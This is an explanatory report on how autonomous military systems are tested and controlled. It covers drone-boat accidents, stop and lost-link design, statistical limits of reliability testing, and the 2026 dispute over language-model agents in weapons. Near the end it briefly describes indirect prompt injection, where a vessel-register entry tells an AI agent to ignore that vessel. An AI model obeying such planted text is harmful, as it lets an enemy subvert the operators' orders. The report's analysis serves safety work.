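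The number of boats that failed together suggests a shared cause. If each of 30 boats had an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of 12 or more failing at once would be about one in 100 million. The Department of Defense precepts call for designers to minimise such common-cause failures when the risk is serious. Sending more boats would not have helped if they all had the same configuration.

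The second failure, on 23 June, nearly killed someone. The most detailed account is in *Project Maven* (Manson, 2026), a book about the Pentagon's AI programmes. Support boats were towing drone boats out of Channel Islands Harbor. The crews had put the drone boats' engines in neutral and turned off their autonomy software, which was supposed to stay off until they were well out to sea. But the autonomy mode came on in one drone boat, which ran software from the defence contractor L3Harris. The software had a rule to keep 80 metres from all other objects. The drone boat sped away while still tied to the towboat, then swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat.

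The towboat's captain had no way to take control and ended up in the water. The drone boat then turned back and approached at speed, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain put his boat in its path, and a third towboat pulled the first captain out. The incident lasted about three minutes.

The 80-metre rule made sense for a boat on the open sea, but a boat under tow could not obey it unless the rope was longer than 80 metres. The boat therefore pulled away as programmed, though this behaviour should have been switched off during the tow.

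Manson reports that a safety investigation traced the accident to an operator on the dock who had mistakenly sent a message that disabled the lock on autonomy mode. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Navy publicly blamed only an "inadvertent command that turned the engine on" and did not answer when asked whether a human or a technical fault had sent it. L3Harris said that the operator was not its employee and that its software had shown it could control boats and equipment from different manufacturers.

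A single mistaken message should not have been able to start an engine beside a crewed boat, so operator error explains only part of the accident. The Department of Defense's precepts already recommended that designers prevent hazardous combinations of modes, and "autonomous" with "under tow" is a clear example. They also recommended that operators know throughout a mission when autonomous behaviours are in use. After the accident, the boats got a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode, which put into practice precepts that were nearly four years old.

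In July 2025, an uncrewed boat stalled unexpectedly during a test off California. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water, Jeans reported for Reuters in August 2025. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) identified the stalled boat as probably Saronic's Corsair and the other as BlackSea's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, which appeared in the video to continue on its course.

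The collision is on video, but its causes are less certain. An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Jeans that the June and July incidents both resulted from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, then indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, according to two of his sources. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product, and the Pentagon described its testing as "competitive and iterative".

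Supporters of fast testing could reasonably reply that trials exist to find such faults and that nobody was seriously hurt, though the towboat captain escaped partly because a colleague was close enough to block the drone boat. Manson also reports that the programme's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel, which now looks wise.

### What a stop command needs

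The watch officer's stop command at the anchorage came too late because noticing, deciding and transmitting all took time. The machine also needs time to respond, and it keeps moving throughout. At speed $v$ it travels

$$d = v\,(t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{transmit}} + t_{\text{execute}}).$$

Suppose a boat is moving at 15 m/s, about 29 knots. If its operator takes 3 seconds to notice a fault and 3 to decide what to do, and the radio and engine controls add 1 second each, the boat travels 120 m in those 8 seconds. Slowing to a stop at an assumed 1.5 m/s² takes another 75 m, for a total of 195 m. The delays in this table are also assumptions, except for Search's five minutes, and the distances don't include slowing down.

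| Who has to stop the machine | Speed | Total delay | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towboat captain with a cut-off switch in reach | 15 m/s | 2 s | 30 m |
| Operator watching one boat | 15 m/s | 8 s | 120 m |
| Operator watching twelve boats | 15 m/s | 25 s | 375 m |
| Fighter pilot who can send a command every five minutes | 250 m/s | up to 300 s | up to 75 km |

Improving the radio would help the operator watching one boat only slightly. Halving the transmission time would shorten the boat's travel by 7.5 m, while an alarm that cut detection from 3 seconds to 1 would shorten it by 30 m. In the last row, no improvement to the link would make the pilot an effective safeguard, so the aircraft would need automatic limits or a different supervisor.

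A fast shutdown does not help if the person who sees the problem cannot trigger it. The towboat captain could tell at once that something was wrong but could do nothing about it. Under the Department of Defense precepts, one operator should keep positive and active control while control passes from one person to another. It should be equally clear who has control during a tow. The captain could carry a switch that cuts the drone boat's engine, and give up that authority only after releasing the rope.

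A fault in the autonomy software may block a stop signal that passes through it, so the engine cut-off should have its own circuit and preferably its own radio. But if anyone could send the stop signal, an enemy could disable a whole fleet. Under the precepts, systems should therefore act only on valid commands from authorised controllers. Designers need to make the authentication strict enough to keep an enemy out, but not so strict that the machine rejects a genuine stop command.

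The operator then needs confirmation, because pressing the button doesn't prove that the engine has stopped. The machine should report its mode, speed and weapon status, and the operator should assume it is still moving until that report arrives. People near the machine need a visible signal too, such as a coloured light.

Finally, the Department of Defense calls for an abort function that puts the system into a safe state, defined as one that poses an acceptable level of risk for the current mode and environment. By that definition, idling was safe for a drone boat alone in calm water but not for one in the path of other fast boats. A stop command for one boat should therefore also alert the others, so that they slow down or steer clear.

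Under the precepts, operators should be able to abort a mission "if appropriate and feasible", but there is no time limit, so a boat that took 30 seconds to respond would arguably comply. A stricter rule would require the worst-case stopping distance to always be shorter than the distance to the nearest person or object the machine could hit. The towed boat in June could never have met that requirement, so its engine should have been impossible to start.

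### When the link fails

A machine that has lost contact can't receive a stop command, so its safety depends on its lost-link behaviour. There are four common options.

| Behaviour | When it works well | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The machine is sound and the route is clear | The route crosses traffic or friendly defences, or the machine is faulty and armed |
| Loiter nearby | The interruption is short and the area is empty | Fuel runs low, traffic arrives or the enemy finds it |
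| Continue the mission | The order is still valid and little time remains | Civilians have moved in or the commander has cancelled the attack |
| Shut down | A boat is in calm, empty water | An aircraft is in flight, or a boat is in a shipping lane or within the enemy's reach |

The Department of Defense lists an unsafe system returning to base among its safety concerns. If the anchorage craft loses its link and heads for the supply ships at 30 knots, their gunners may mistake it for an attack boat. It should therefore approach slowly, from a direction the gunners know about. The precepts also call for operators to be able to set alternative recovery points before or during the mission, so the craft could wait at a buoy well away from the ships.

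The longer a boat stays shut down, the greater the risk. In a current of 0.5 m/s, an idle boat drifts 18 km in ten hours. It may also be hard to see. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) reports that after an uncrewed research boat and a recreational vessel collided, US accident investigators found that the research boat had been difficult to detect and lacked proper monitoring. An idle boat should switch on lights and broadcast its position, although in wartime this would also help the enemy find it. In California, tugs were available to tow the idle boats ashore, but there may be none where the Navy sends its boats next. The first of the Navy's boats was already on deployment by October 2026, according to *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (Seck, 2026).

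Designers must also decide how long a radio link must be silent before the craft treats it as lost. If the anchorage craft waits 60 seconds at 15 m/s, it travels 900 m under orders that nobody can change. Waiting only 5 seconds cuts that distance to 75 m, but a brief radio fade or deliberate enemy jamming could then send the craft home in the middle of a raid.

The craft can have different delays for its weapons and its movement. In a harbour full of fishing boats, it could hold fire after 5 seconds without contact, stay in the area for a minute in case contact returns, and then go slowly to the buoy. If there are no civilians on the water and the ships carry hundreds of people, the commander might reasonably authorise the craft to keep firing until the 40 minutes run out.

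The strongest reasons for keeping the fixed actions that older aircraft follow are that nobody can correct a bad choice once the link has failed, and that nearby crews can avoid the machine only if they know what it will do. These reasons apply even to an agent that could in principle choose among the options itself and might sometimes choose better than its designers. To stop the enemy from exploiting the fixed actions, commanders can change the recovery point and route for every mission and tell only their own side.

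## The Pentagon's 2025 testing guidebook: how much evidence is enough

The drone boats off California and the YFQ-42A failed during trials, which is better than failing in combat. But trials have to end, and somebody then has to decide whether the evidence justifies sending the machine into combat. US policy requires realistic tests but sets no number.

In September 2025 the Department of Defense published its guidebook on testing autonomous systems, mainly for the government teams that test such machines independently during development. Its advice is not binding, and the department does not claim that the methods guarantee success. The guidebook sets no general figure for how much evidence is enough. The department advises each programme to write down, before deployment, how much risk it will tolerate.

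### Breaking the mission into tasks

The crew of an ordinary patrol boat notices fog and slows down. On an uncrewed boat the software has to do this, so testers must check its reactions to weather that they could otherwise leave to the crew. The department estimates that the weather, terrain, traffic, enemy actions and friendly forces a machine might meet could easily combine into billions or trillions of situations. Even at the anchorage, nine factors, such as visibility and the number of attackers, produce a billion combinations if testers consider ten levels of each.

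Testers therefore start from the mission and break it into tasks, each with the conditions in which the craft must perform it. They also specify how the craft should behave during each task, because a craft that reaches every attack boat by cutting across the bows of the supply ships has done its task badly. Testing starts with single components, such as the camera and its classifier, then moves to groups of components, the whole craft and several craft together.

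At each level, testers alternate between large batches of cheap simulations and a few realistic trials. The simulations show the conditions in which the craft nearly always succeeds and those in which it nearly always fails. Testers would learn little from live trials in either, so they reserve those trials for the conditions in between. If the results at sea differ from the simulated ones, the simulator is usually wrong, and testers must fix it and rerun the earlier batch.

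Testers also search for failures deliberately. Software can look for conditions where a small change flips the result, and a team of people can play an enemy. Analysts can go through each command the craft gives and ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, give it, mistime it or continue it for too long. The department describes a case in which experts did this for an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory safety processes, but the experts found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. One issue was that the procedures for handing control between human and software were sometimes ambiguous.

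Testers should also record the software's internal decisions, which the department calls cognitive instrumentation. Suppose the craft attacks a harbour pilot's launch in a simulation. The log might show that the classifier's training data included no launches with canopies, or that the classifier identified the launch correctly but another program used an old position. The first problem requires more training data, and the second requires a code fix. Logs also reveal near misses, such as the craft repeatedly breaking off at 505 m, just short of its 500 m limit.

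Engineers then assemble the evidence into an assurance case, and officials certify the craft one task at a time. They might certify it to patrol and report but not to attack.

### Hidden AI and missing prohibitions

The department attributes much of the difficulty to the number of possible situations and to software whose workings testers can't inspect. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2023) quotes a US commission that had already concluded in 2021 that AI would need "an entirely new type" of testing.

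CNAS, whose report came out six months before the guidebook, focuses more on how the Pentagon buys software. Contractors may not tell testers that a component uses machine learning. CNAS calls this "hidden AI" and wants contracts to require disclosure. If testers think that the anchorage craft's radar filter follows fixed rules, they might try it in ten conditions when it needs a thousand. CNAS also wants the department to supply common, validated simulation tools so that programmes don't each have to build their own. This would save work and make results easier to compare, but every programme would be exposed to the same errors. If the standard model of a fishing boat made its crew too easy to detect, every programme would overestimate its craft's safety.

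In the Naval Postgraduate School study *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Fasano and Silva (2026) find the central gap earlier, in the requirements. Programmes usually specify what a machine must do but rarely write formal "negative requirements", which state what it must never do. Fasano and Silva would put these prohibitions in separate software, a "sidecar", which would enforce them however often developers change the mission software.

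Fasano and Silva's study is conceptual and contains no performance data, but it makes a good point about requirements. Testers can't count failures until somebody has defined them, and "never attack with a crewed vessel within 500 m" is a usable definition. However, the sidecar, like other run-time monitors, would struggle to enforce that rule. Fasano and Silva also want prohibitions to hold "under any conditions", while testers can only show that violations are probably rare.

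### A test plan for the anchorage craft

Before the first test, the commander, lawyers and engineers should agree on what counts as a failure and on the pass marks. If they wait for the results, they will be tempted to blame an awkward failure on the test equipment. Here a failure means the craft oversteps its order or harms protected people or friendly forces. The testers must show with 95% confidence that failures occur on fewer than 1 in 1,000 missions and that the craft stops at least 70% of raids. These pass marks and the plan's quantities are invented.

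| Step | What testers do | What they can learn | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Show it 20,000 harbour images that its developers have never seen | Precision and recall for each type of vessel | Whether the craft acts correctly on what it identifies |
| Bench | Run all the software on the craft's own computer in real time | Whether it orders an abort quickly enough | The effects of waves, salt and vibration |
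| Random simulation | Run at least 2,995 missions with the usual mix of weather and traffic | How rare failures are | Anything the simulator gets wrong |
| Search | Hunt for conditions that make the craft fail | Which situations are dangerous | How common those situations are |
| Live craft, simulated attackers | Run 60 missions at sea near crewed launches, without live weapons | Whether the simulator matches the sea | Rare failures |
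| Live raids | Have an opposing team send 20 raids of target boats | How often the craft stops a raid | Tactics that the team didn't think of |

### Where 2,995 comes from

Suppose each mission independently has the same probability $p$ of a failure. The probability of $n$ missions without one is $(1-p)^n$. Testers want a craft this bad to pass only rarely, so for a confidence level $C$ they require

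$$(1-p)^n \le 1-C.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $\ln(1-p)$, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest sufficient number:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)},$$

rounded up. At 95% confidence this is close to $3/p$.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free missions needed | Time at sea at four missions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 75 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 2 years |
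| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 20 years |

A craft that fails on 1 in 1,000 missions has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 missions, and so of failing the test. That 95% is not the probability that a craft that passes is safe. The test can also reject a good craft. One that fails on only 1 in 10,000 missions, a tenth of the 1-in-1,000 limit, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995.

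If one failure occurs in the 2,995 missions, the testers can claim only that the rate is below about 1 in 630. To claim 1 in 1,000 despite one failure, they need an $n$ that satisfies

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} \le 1-C,$$

where the second term is the probability of exactly one failure. The answer is 4,742 missions, or 1,747 more. Testers should decide before they start whether to allow one failure. If they plan 2,995 missions and extend the test only when a failure spoils it, a craft with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 gets a second chance, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

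The 4,742 figure also assumes that the software does not change during testing. Engineers will want to fix whatever caused the failure. Once they do, the earlier missions are evidence only about the old version, and the strict approach is to restart the mission count from zero.

### What 20 live raids can show

Suppose the craft stops 18 of the 20 live raids. That is 90%, but a somewhat worse craft could have been lucky. The lower confidence bound $L$ is the success rate at which a craft would stop 18 or more raids only 5% of the time:

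$$\sum_{k=18}^{20}\binom{20}{k}L^k(1-L)^{20-k} = 0.05.$$

The solution is $L \approx 0.72$, so the testers can claim with 95% confidence that the craft stops at least 72% of such raids, which is just enough to pass. If it had stopped all 20, the bound would have been 86%, about the same as for stopping 180 out of 200.

But suppose ten raids came across open water and ten from behind merchant ships, and both misses were in the second group. The lower bound for 8 successes out of 10 is only 49%. Since the enemy can choose the approach, the craft should fail on this evidence, or at least go back for more trials against the second kind of raid.

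### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas treat every mission as new evidence, and missions often resemble each other too closely for that. Suppose testers build 3,000 simulated missions from recordings of 30 evenings, 100 missions to an evening. Missions from one evening share the same weather and fishing boats, so they tend to succeed or fail together. A common rule of thumb for the equivalent number of independent missions is

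$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of missions per evening and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 missions are worth about 275 independent ones, and testers can rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 90 rather than 1 in 1,000. Using more craft doesn't remove the problem, since IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, warns that machines with the same design and training might all fail at once.

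Test conditions also have to match wartime conditions. If the craft meets five crewed vessels per mission in the trials and 50 in the real anchorage, its failure rate per mission could be about ten times higher there, even though its software recognises each vessel just as reliably.

Software changes are harder to deal with because a repair can do damage. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. Testers can be confident in a fix only after the new version has run for a long time without failing. To reduce the testing burden, the Department of Defense recommends "code isolation", in which developers keep safety-critical software separate from the rest. A change to the map display then needs only a light test, while a change to the classifier needs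 a full one. This works only if the rest of the software cannot interfere with the safety-critical part. For example, a display that slows down a shared computer could still delay an abort.

Finally, an enemy looks for tactics that work rather than choosing them at random. Suppose 1% of the possible approach patterns would defeat the craft. Random trials would put its effectiveness at about 99%, but an enemy who tries 100 different patterns has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then use it every night. More random trials would only measure the 99% more precisely. Testers need to search for the patterns that defeat the craft, and to repeat the search as the enemy learns.

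### Why testing alone can't show very low failure rates

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 missions may still be too high for a large fleet. At that rate, a navy with 100 craft that each go out 300 times a year should expect three failures a year. To expect only one failure in ten years, it needs a rate of 1 in 300,000. To show that the craft meet that rate, testers would have to complete about 900,000 missions without a failure, which would take more than 600 years at four missions a day.

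Aviation engineers faced a more extreme version of this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy at that limit would run for 1,141,550 years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for a first failure to 114 years, but a single failure would still give only a poor estimate of the rate.

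Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement, which engineers call reliability growth, can still take too long to show the required reliability. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which the probability that the program would fail on a given input fell from 98% after the first bug fix to less than 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted curve, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

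Littlewood and Strigini found a similar slowdown in a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total test time grew nearly twelvefold while the average time to the next failure less than quadrupled. Bugs that cause frequent failures appear early, and the ones that remain are hard to find because they rarely cause failures. The Department of Defense recommends growth curves for autonomous systems. They could help the anchorage craft's managers judge whether it will reach 1 in 1,000 by spring, but they are of little use for predicting when it will reach 1 in 300,000.

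Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what failure-free operation means to an assessor who starts out knowing nothing. After $t_0$ missions without a failure, the probability that the next $t$ will also go well is

$$R = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

When the numbers are equal, this is one half. So even after 2,995 perfect missions, such an assessor should think the craft is as likely as not to fail within the next 2,995.

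### How simulation, searching and prior evidence help

Computing has become much cheaper since 1993. The 900,000 missions would last 600,000 hours in real time, but 1,000 computers simulating them at ten times normal speed could finish in 60 hours. The department notes that some decision software behaves realistically only at normal speed. At that speed, the same computers would still need only 25 days.

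In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a review of their argument 20 years on, Littlewood and Strigini accept that fast simulation changes the problem. The doubt is then about the test equipment, including the "oracle", the program or person that decides whether each result was correct. If the oracle lacks the information that a simulated boat had two people under a canopy, it will record an attack on them as a success, and running 900,000 missions won't correct the mistake.

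Live trials can't confirm a rate of 1 in 300,000 either, but they can check the quantities that determine it. Suppose the craft has to recognise a crewed launch by the time it is 700 m away, so that it can break off before 500 m. In the simulator, it recognises launches at 900 m on average, with a standard deviation of 60 m. At sea the average is similar, at 880 m, but the standard deviation is 150 m. If both distributions are roughly normal, the craft recognises the launch too late about once in 2,300 encounters in the simulator and once in nine at sea. The department therefore advises testers to compare the spread of results as well as the average.

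According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Josh Wallin, who wrote the CNAS report, said that DARPA's dogfighting software won in simulation but then performed differently in a real aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2024) concluded that digital methods can reduce physical testing but cannot replace real-world tests of complex phenomena.

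Deliberate searching saves effort in another way. A random sample contains few dangerous situations, so testers can run those separately and weight the results by how often each situation occurs:

$$p = \sum_j w_j p_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the share of missions that involve situation $j$ and $p_j$ is the failure rate in it. Suppose a crewed launch appears in the middle of an attack on 1% of missions. With 299 failure-free runs of that situation, testers can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 there, so it contributes less than 1 in 10,000 to the overall rate. Random missions would have to number 29,956 to support a limit that low. The saving depends on knowing the 1%. If the pilots' station moves closer to the ships and launches appear on 10% of missions, the contribution could be ten times larger. Testers also need separate evidence about the other 99% of missions, since the search may have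 missed a dangerous situation altogether.

Testers must therefore keep results from the search separate from those from random missions. If the craft fails on 5% of runs in the worst situations they can find, its failure rate in service is probably much lower. Testing only easy situations has the opposite problem, because the failure rate in service may be much higher than the one measured.

Prior evidence can also shorten a test. If the craft is a small modification of one that has already performed well, assessors might credit it with $b$ failure-free missions before testing. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, $t_0$ becomes $b+t_0$. With a credit of 2,000 missions, about 1,000 new ones would be as convincing as 2,995 without the credit.

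But someone has to justify the 2,000. Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure how similar two pieces of software are, and a retrained classifier may differ from its predecessor in ways nobody can describe. A developer's good record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a company has built ten successful systems out of ten, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one a success probability of $(10+1)/(10+2)$, or 92%. The remaining 8% chance of failure is far too high for the record to replace testing.

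### An assurance case and its weakest link

Suppose the engineers want to support the claim that, in visibility above 2 km, the craft attacks a crewed vessel on fewer than 1 in 1,000 missions in this anchorage. The department advises them to list "defeaters", reasons the claim might be false despite the evidence.

| Part of the argument | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The craft holds fire when visibility drops below 2 km | Trials in fog and at dusk | The visibility sensor fails in the same fog as the camera |
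| In good visibility, it rarely attacks a crewed vessel | 2,995 failure-free simulated missions | Real fishing boats look different from simulated ones |
| It breaks off when a launch appears late | Bench tests and 60 live missions | A delay too rare to appear in 60 missions |
| The craft in service runs the software that passed the tests | Signed records of each version | An urgent patch the night before |

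The weakest part of the case is the assumption that simulated fishing boats resemble real ones. Most of the numerical claim depends on it, and only 60 live missions test it. Suppose the engineers are 95% confident of the failure rate if the simulator is realistic, but only 80% confident that it is. Littlewood and Strigini suggest handling such doubts cautiously, by assuming that the system fails whenever an assumption is false. The engineers can then claim about 76% confidence ($0.95 \times 0.80$). Running ten times as many simulations would raise this to 80% at most. Spending a week photographing real fishing boats with the craft's own camera would probably strengthen the case more.

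The department accepts weaker evidence about the main software if a separate safety monitor, called a run-time assurance system, has been validated and enforces the limits. On the anchorage craft, such a system could block shots from outside the square, but the engineers would still need all of the evidence about crewed vessels.

### Slow tests, untested weapons and staged fielding

During two years of wartime trials, attack boats would keep reaching ships that the craft might have protected, and the enemy would have changed its boats by the time the craft passed. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones. Protection from the enemy depends largely on sophisticated technology, even though simple, conservative designs are better for protecting against a system's own faults.

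Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, has warned against letting competition with China cut testing short, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. Forces would then discover in battle, against an adversary trying to defeat them, that their systems don't work as intended. A weapon that fails this way doesn't save the lives its hurried approval was supposed to save, and it may kill other people.

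Suppose the craft would save three lives a month, so that six more months of testing would cost 18. Suppose there is also a probability $f$ that it has a flaw which the extra tests would reveal and which would otherwise kill 60 people. On average, fielding it now saves more lives if

$$60f < 18, \quad \text{or} \quad f < 0.3.$$

So the argument for speed can be right even for a weapon that might well be flawed. But nobody can estimate $f$ without a fair amount of testing, and a flaw shared by 100 identical craft could kill many more than 60. The commander also can't treat the deaths as interchangeable, because the law of war requires feasible precautions to protect fishermen.

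Some of the delay is avoidable. CNAS recommends adapting test-safety rules to uncrewed machines, whose crashes often cost only money. That would allow riskier trials in empty water, but the capsized towboat off California shows that the rules should also account for people nearby.

Staged fielding is a better answer to both sides than picking a single date. It combines the department's task-by-task certification with its advice to keep testing after a system enters service. For the anchorage craft, the stages could be:

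| Stage | What the craft may do | What it must show before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patrol with an empty launcher, report attack boats and record which vessels it would have attacked | No wrong choices in enough missions to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | Attack after an officer has checked each target on a separate camera | Few requests that the officer has to refuse, and enough raids stopped |
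| 3 | Attack while an officer watches and can stop it | The same results after the enemy has changed tactics |
| 4 | Carry on under its order if the link fails | |

The craft is useful from the first night because its reports warn the ships' gunners. It also gathers evidence in the real anchorage, among the real fishing fleet. If 20 craft each patrol twice a night, they will complete 2,995 missions in 75 nights. But the 40 missions on each night are not independent. With the correlation of 0.1 used earlier, the navy would need about a year to collect the equivalent of 2,995 independent missions. Someone also has to find out what each vessel really was, or the craft's wrong choices will go unnoticed.

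The first stage provides little evidence about effectiveness, since an enemy has no reason to change tactics against a craft that never fires. Testers begin to get that evidence only in the second stage. In that stage, they must count each wrong target that the officer refuses as a failure of the craft, even though nobody was hurt, because there may be no officer to refuse it in the fourth stage.

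A commander who has just lost a ship may want to skip a stage. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a system might face less stringent requirements early in its service life, but they regard this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and nobody should disguise it by overstating the technical evidence. A commander who moves the craft to the fourth stage after 500 missions should therefore sign a statement that the evidence can at best rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 170 and cannot rule out one of 1 in 1,000.

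A change to the classifier should send the craft back to the first stage. If developers retrain the classifier every month to keep up with the enemy's camouflage, the craft will never leave that stage. The navy would then have to choose between a frozen classifier that the enemy gradually learns to fool and an up-to-date one tested almost entirely in simulation.

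## Language models as tactical agents: the reliability dispute of 2026

Engineers testing the anchorage craft can list its tasks, and its classifier only sorts vessels into types. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, has no fixed list of tasks because it will attempt almost anything described in words. In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense fell out over whether these models were reliable enough to run weapons without human involvement, and over who should decide.

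### From a written order to an action

A language model produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers connect it to tools, such as a camera, a chart database or a steering program, and run it in a loop. The model receives the order and the latest observations, and writes what to do next. Ordinary software carries out that step, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. Developers may give the agent a memory that lasts between missions, or let it hand parts of the job to other copies of itself.

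An officer could then order the anchorage craft, in plain English, to keep attack boats away from the supply ships without endangering the fishing fleet. She wouldn't have to foresee every case. If a trawler with a dead engine drifted across the patrol route, a good agent would go round it even without a rule about trawlers. But no software can check the order for gaps before launch, as it can with the Naval Postgraduate School's formal missions, because the order's meaning depends on how the model interprets "endangering".

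*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), a proposal for governing military AI agents, uses the term "interpretive divergence" for a failure in which the agent understands a command differently from the operator and acts on that understanding. An enemy can cause this by planting false intelligence that leads the agent to interpret a genuine order in the enemy's favor.

Using tools also exposes the model to attack, because a language model receives its orders and its data as the same kind of text. If the craft looks up a vessel in a register, and the entry contains an instruction for AI systems to ignore that vessel, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Checking the entry's format would not help, since the instruction is valid text.

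Long missions also give small errors many chances to occur. Suppose the agent makes a decision every ten seconds for 40 minutes, or 240 in all, and gets each one right 99.9% of the time. If its errors are independent, the probability of a mission without any mistake is

$$0.999^{240} \approx 0.79,$$

so about one mission in five contains at least one. Many of these mistakes would be harmless, and the agent might correct some of them. But each decision builds on the earlier ones, so a wrong label at minute 5 can affect everything up to minute 40.

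According to Anthropic's chief executive, the US military was using Claude in early 2026 for work such as intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The department plans to go further with its Agent Network project, which is supposed to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

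### The demand for "any lawful use"

That project comes from an AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026 for the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth also wanted models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military use. He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

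Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept the new language, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion. Anthropic refused a day before the deadline.

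Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to run fully autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and engage targets with no human in the loop. He added that such weapons could not match the judgment of trained troops without proper oversight, and that the necessary guardrails did not yet exist. He did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. Anthropic had offered to work with the Department of War on making the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

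The Pentagon's case came mainly from Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whose office helps review autonomous weapons before development. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI*, Michael said he wanted guardrails "tuned for military applications". He argued that Congress and the department already had rules for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that it would be undemocratic for a company to add its own.

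Michael also objected on practical grounds, as he explained on a podcast in March. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that he had confronted the company with scenarios such as a swarm of drones or a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond. He said Anthropic offered an exception each time, which he found unworkable because he couldn't predict every use of AI for the next 20 years. Anthropic disputed parts of his account and described its restrictions as narrow.

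An unnamed official made a similar complaint in Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, saying "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." The official added that the Pentagon is responsible for following US law regardless of Anthropic's policy. In an attack, much of that responsibility falls on the commander who orders it, and she can properly take it only if she can roughly foresee how the weapon will behave. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told DefenseScoop that the technology "fails in unpredictable ways", and said she hoped Anthropic was asking about military uses in order to help make them safe.

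Anthropic and the Pentagon both publicly disclaimed roughly the same use of AI in weapons, at least for the present, but disagreed about whether a contract should forbid it. On the day Anthropic refused, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department did not want to use AI "to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to The Indiana Lawyer's *US military would only use Anthropic’s AI technology in legal ways*.

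The contract would matter if the rules changed. US policy permits autonomous weapons after a senior review, and the president ordered a rewrite of that policy in June. Permission for "any lawful use" would automatically cover anything the new rules allowed, while Anthropic's restriction would stay in place. But a supplier's blanket restriction is crude because, unless someone negotiates an exception, it applies equally to a weapon that hunts people in a town and one that intercepts missiles in space.

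The word "lawful" also does little to specify how often a weapon may fail. A defender of the Pentagon's position could reply that the department's own reviews should reject an unreliable weapon, but that depends on how strict the reviewers are, and Hegseth's strategy pushes them toward speed. He wrote that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning a mismatch between what an AI system does and what people want from it. He also wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of public release. That target applies to AI models generally, not specifically to weapons, but 30 days of flawless trials at four missions a day could rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 40.

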